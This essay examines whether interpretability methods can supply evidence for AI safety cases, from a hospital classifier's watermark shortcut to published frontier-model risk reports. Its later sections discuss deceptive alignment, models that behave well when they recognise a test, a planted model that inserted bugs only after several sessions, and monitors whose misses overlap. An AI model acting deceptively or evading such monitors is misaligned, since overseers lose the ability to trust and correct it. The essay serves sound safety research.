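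Feakins and colleagues sketch such a case for a frontier AI system. Their top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. Beneath it are claims about two hazards: output that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Each of these claims rests on controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Interpretability supplies one piece of evidence near the bottom of the diagram, a measurement of how often the model recognised that it was being tested. The case is only an illustration, so this measurement is given as a placeholder, "X%".

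Every step in a safety case is open to doubts that would defeat it, which assurance engineers call defeaters. The list of hazards may omit one, such as poor performance on children. The sub-claims may all be true without establishing the top claim, for example if radiologists read less carefully once they trust the classifier. The evidence may come from another hospital's X-rays. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without an argument linking the two, a reviewer can't see which doubts the evidence needs to address.

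A safety case can leave some risk, and a risk owner decides whether to accept it. Under the British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop reducing the risk when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A guarantee that holds 95 per cent of the time can therefore be enough for a classifier that works alongside a radiologist but far too weak for one that works alone.

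### The watermark claim, premise by premise

Suppose that one sub-claim is "the watermark does not affect this classifier's diagnoses", and the evidence is that an attribution method gave the watermark a score near zero on 1,000 X-rays. The evidence supports the sub-claim only with four premises:

- identity: the network that the hospital explained is the network it uses, with the same weights, image processing and arithmetic
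- computation: the reported scores are close to the scores that the method defines
- detection: if the network relied on the watermark, the scores would show it
- coverage: the 1,000 X-rays are like the ones the hospital will take.

Sampling bounds for Shapley values provide the computation premise, as does a check that integrated gradients add up to the change in the network's output from the baseline. Theorems about the network itself satisfy the identity premise, but a certificate for a smoothed model satisfies it only if the hospital also uses the smoothed model for diagnosis. No theorem provides coverage, because coverage depends on how the hospital chose its X-rays.

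The safety case depends mostly on detecting whether the network relies on the watermark, and the impossibility theorem shows that complete and linear attributions cannot do this in general. Dictionary recovery would help if its conditions held, because a network that represented watermarks would then have a watermark feature that the hospital could find. Verification can check for reliance on the watermark by proving that no change to its pixels alters the diagnosis, but only for X-rays on which the verifier finishes.

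If the hospital instead deletes the watermark from each X-ray and reruns the network, it measures the effect the sub-claim is about. It can then drop the detection premise, provided that the editing leaves no traces of its own, but it still needs the identity and coverage premises.

Attributions are more useful before anyone suspects the watermark. If a saliency map highlights a corner of the image, the hospital can confirm the problem by deleting the watermark, without needing a theorem. But if the map highlights only the lungs, the hospital has learned little unless it knows how often such maps miss a shortcut.

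According to Feakins and colleagues, the first line of defence in risk management is to eliminate the hazard. If the watermark always appears in the same corner, the hospital can crop that corner before the image reaches the network. The diagnosis then cannot depend on those pixels, whatever the network has learned. This is a complete proof and requires no explanation method. Cropping doesn't stop the network from recognising the same scanner by its contrast, so the hospital would need a separate sub-claim about scanners.

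### Measuring how often an explanation misses

An experiment can supply the detection premise when no theorem does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it reported brain regions that predicted emotional situations. Méloux and colleagues describe the same problem in interpretability, where attributions, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

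The hospital needs to test the method on networks that do rely on the watermark. It could train copies of its network on data in which the watermark accompanies disease, confirm that they rely on the watermark by deleting it, and count how many the attributions expose. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its own network relies on the watermark, and that 95 per cent of networks that ignore watermarks get a low score. If 60 per cent of the copies also get a low score, a low score for the hospital's network reduces that chance only to 14 per cent. If 5 per cent of the copies do, it reduces the chance to about 1 per cent.

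A test needs at least 59 planted copies, with no misses, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent. Even then, a shortcut that a network learned by accident may look different from one that researchers planted.

### Nine guarantees and the four questions

The columns below follow the four questions about a guarantee, with the watermark claim as the test of relevance.

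| Guarantee | Object | Assumptions | Tightness | Relevance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy bounds | the score that the search maximises | diminishing returns fail for most network scores | at least 63 per cent of the best value, where the theorem applies | value of a subset, not reliance on a feature | no support for claims about a network |
| Completeness | the network itself | hold unless the output jumps or the path follows a kink | exact, apart from a measurable numerical gap | a zero can hide an effect | a check on the software, not on reliance |
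| Shapley sampling bounds | any set function | random sampling, which the user controls | loose, though measured errors are small | only the distance to the Shapley value | supports the computation premise |
| Sparse interaction recovery | the response to masked inputs | sparsity, which varies by task | proof covers only the decoding step | effects of removing features | cite the test on fresh masks, not the theorem |
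| Stability certificates | usually a smoothed model | few for smoothing | one to four added patches in practice | small changes only | usable if the smoothed model is the one in service |
| Soft stability | the original network | independent random draws | as tight as the number of runs allows | ordinary variation, not chosen changes | supports a claim about rates |
| Linear estimates | the network near one activation | smoothness with an unknown constant | errors of 7 to 69 per cent in tests | effect of a component | use them to choose what to patch, then cite the patching |
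| Dictionary recovery | activations that are exact sums of features | rare co-occurrence is doubtful, and nobody can observe the true features | exact only in a limit | a missing feature proves little | no support for claims of absence |
| Verification | the network or a part of it | exact weights, plus a limit on rounding | exact on small networks, often vacuous on large ones | yes, if the region contains the change | the strongest support where it finishes |

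Some guarantees are more useful for a safety case when the claim is closer to what the theorem establishes. Soft stability provides little evidence about the watermark, but it can support the claim that revealing a few more patches at random rarely changes a diagnosis based on the highlighted ones. A greedy search can support the claim that ten regions are enough to reproduce a prediction, though not that they are the best ten.

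A reviewer can check the assumptions behind the sampling-based guarantees by inspecting the procedure, but the number of tests limits how reliable a rate such as the one soft stability gives can be.

### How many tests a rare failure requires

If a system fails with probability p on each input, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p at 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

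n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed from three million to about 4.7 million. A computer that processes 100 images a second can run three million tests in just over eight hours, but a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would need 41 years to collect that many.

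Testing altered copies of the same X-rays doesn't solve the problem. If the hospital makes 100 slightly altered versions of each of 30,000 X-rays, it has three million images. But if the network's failures depend on the patient, all 100 versions of an X-ray tend to pass or fail together. The hospital then has only about 30,000 independent tests, which can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in a million.

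The result also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that takes 1 per cent of its X-rays, and the network fails on every X-ray from that scanner. The failure rate is now 1 in 100, 10,000 times the limit that the tests established. The calculation does not apply to attacks either, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the system fails.

A proof can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the hospital could prove that the network never fails on an identifiable 90 per cent of its future X-rays. Any failures would be among the other 10 per cent, where a rate of 1 in 100,000 would keep the overall rate at one in a million. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 300,000 tests drawn from that 10 per cent. To reduce testing in this way, a proof must cover a whole class of inputs, as the compact proofs for small transformers and the argument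 from cropping do. Certificates for tiny regions around existing X-rays do not help, because a new patient's X-ray will hardly ever fall inside one.

### Assertions that software can check

Safety evidence also has to stay current as developers retrain and reassemble a system. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a machine-readable record called a Formal Safety Assertion, which contains a property, a description, a metric, a value, a link to the evidence and the context in which the claim applies. In one example, the property is robustness to small image changes, the metric is accuracy under a standard attack, and the value is 0.85. The context names the network type, the dataset and the software version.

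The record also contains a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file. If anyone changes a single weight, the hash no longer matches, and the software can reject the old evidence. This check automatically enforces most of the identity premise. For example, a hospital that had updated its network could not present an explanation of the old version as evidence about the new one.

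Zhao then defines rules for passing assertions along as developers combine parts. A dependency rule, for example, makes "this system is truthful" valid only if separate records confirm that its data are accurate and that it retrieves the right documents. A propagation rule can also change the type of claim. The claim that a dataset is free of personal information is either true or false, but a model trained on that dataset gets a score for how well it resists attacks that try to tell whether a given example was in the training data. A policy check uses the resulting graph to block any release that doesn't meet the policy.

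The record is formal, but that does not make its contents true. An accuracy of 0.85 under attack is a test result, and a stronger attack could lower it. The combination rules also need proofs. For an ensemble of two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests the minimum, 0.6, as a conservative value. But if the scores are shares of inputs and the two models fail on different ones, one or the other fails on 60 per cent of inputs. If the wrong model wins the vote each time, the ensemble is right on only 40 per cent. A policy that requires at least 0.5 would then approve the ensemble based on the suggested score of 0.6, although its actual score is 0.4.

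The same risk arises for explanations. A record could contain the right hash, a link to the logs and the result that attributions satisfy completeness to within 1 per cent. If a rule counted that result as evidence that the network ignores watermarks, the software would repeat this invalid inference at every release.

### Interpretability in published risk arguments

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published several arguments that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act autonomously in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent review by the evaluation organisation METR.

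Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misalignment as eight claims followed by limitations. One claim is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment in a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the training process and the alignment assessment. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable only if the four kinds of evidence would not all fail for the same reason, such as a model behaving well whenever it detects a test.

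Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, uses interpretability as supporting evidence. It cites a "limited amount" of work on the internals of recent models as further reassurance. It also cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test, then repeated the behavioural tests. The model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

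That experiment also depends on the assumption that suppressing these representations would bring out the model's misbehaviour if it were hiding it until it believed a situation was real. No theorem guarantees this, since awareness of a test could also be stored elsewhere in the activations. Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect such misalignment, and relies mainly on monitored use of the model inside the company.

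The company has also tested its audits on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. The audits succeeded in three exercises. In the fourth and most recent, they missed a model that introduced bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, though a separate monitoring system caught the behaviour. If the four exercises counted as independent trials, one miss would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a miss rate as high as 75 per cent. The exercises differed too much for that figure to be an estimate, but it indicates how little four trials can establish.

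By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the rating changed because of the models' behavior rather than a finding about their internals.

Internal evidence has become more prominent with more recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of audits, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates the direction or size of this awareness's effect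 on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the audits. The 43 per cent figure also depends on the tools and the judge, whose error rates are unknown.

Explanations in plain language have the same problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes training Claude to explain its own activations in text. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers can't check the text directly. Instead, they train a second copy of Claude to reconstruct the activation from the text, and judge the explanation by how accurate the reconstruction is. The method has had practical successes, such as helping to find training data that made a model answer English questions in other languages. But an accurate reconstruction shows only that the second copy can recover the activation from the text. A human reader might understand the same text differently.

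### Proof or one more fallible layer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that recent breakthroughs had put interpretability research on the right track, with a real chance of success, but that AI was advancing faster than the means to understand it. The reasoning behind this optimism is that a deceptive model can give whatever answers its developers want, but faking its internal computation seems much harder.

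Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, once shared this view and now rejects part of it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that people who see the flaws in behavioural tests often overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability, including superposition and the errors of its best tools. It is especially hard to prove that a network has no mechanism for deception, because researchers could always have missed one. Nanda expects interpretability to improve safeguards as one part of a portfolio but not to make them highly reliable, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He calls this forecast uncertain and says that large numbers of AI researchers could overturn it.

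One commenter on the post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could avoid having to prove a negative by running only the part they understood. Like the smoothed classifier, this would make a guarantee apply by changing the deployed model. Another commenter replied that explanations so far account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they address.

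Two large interpretability teams have since moved away from complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which the team can measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could affect safety within 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is the need to investigate incidents. Another is that less of a model's reasoning now appears in its written output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey says this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations directly.

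Investigating an incident depends less on the detection premise than certifying a model does. The investigators already know something went wrong, and they can test a proposed cause by changing it and running the model again. Missing a cause delays their work, but an unsafe system can go into use if its safety case overlooks a danger.

A proof would remove the need to ask what a tool misses, but Feakins and colleagues doubt that proofs are achievable for general-purpose networks, noting that formal methods have long struggled with more modest software. That comparison is becoming weaker, since Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale. Making proofs easier to produce would help with work such as compact proofs, which researchers have had to design by hand. But it wouldn't tighten a bound that multiplies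 the worst cases of dozens of layers, or supply an exact definition of deception for a verifier to check. In the near term, proofs are therefore more promising for the ordinary software around a network, such as the code that crops the watermark or restricts which files a model can access.

For the network itself, the case for another fallible layer depends on whether its errors overlap with those of the others. Suppose one monitor reads activations, another reads the model's written reasoning, and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, 1 per cent of the actions get past both. If both miss the same actions, 10 per cent get past and the second monitor adds nothing. Nanda hopes that interpretability will provide a signal whose errors differ from those of behavioural tests, but a safety case would need measurements of the overlap. Showing with 95 per cent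 confidence that the combined miss rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 independent dangerous actions, all caught. Showing that the monitors together reach Nanda's 99.9 per cent takes 2,995.
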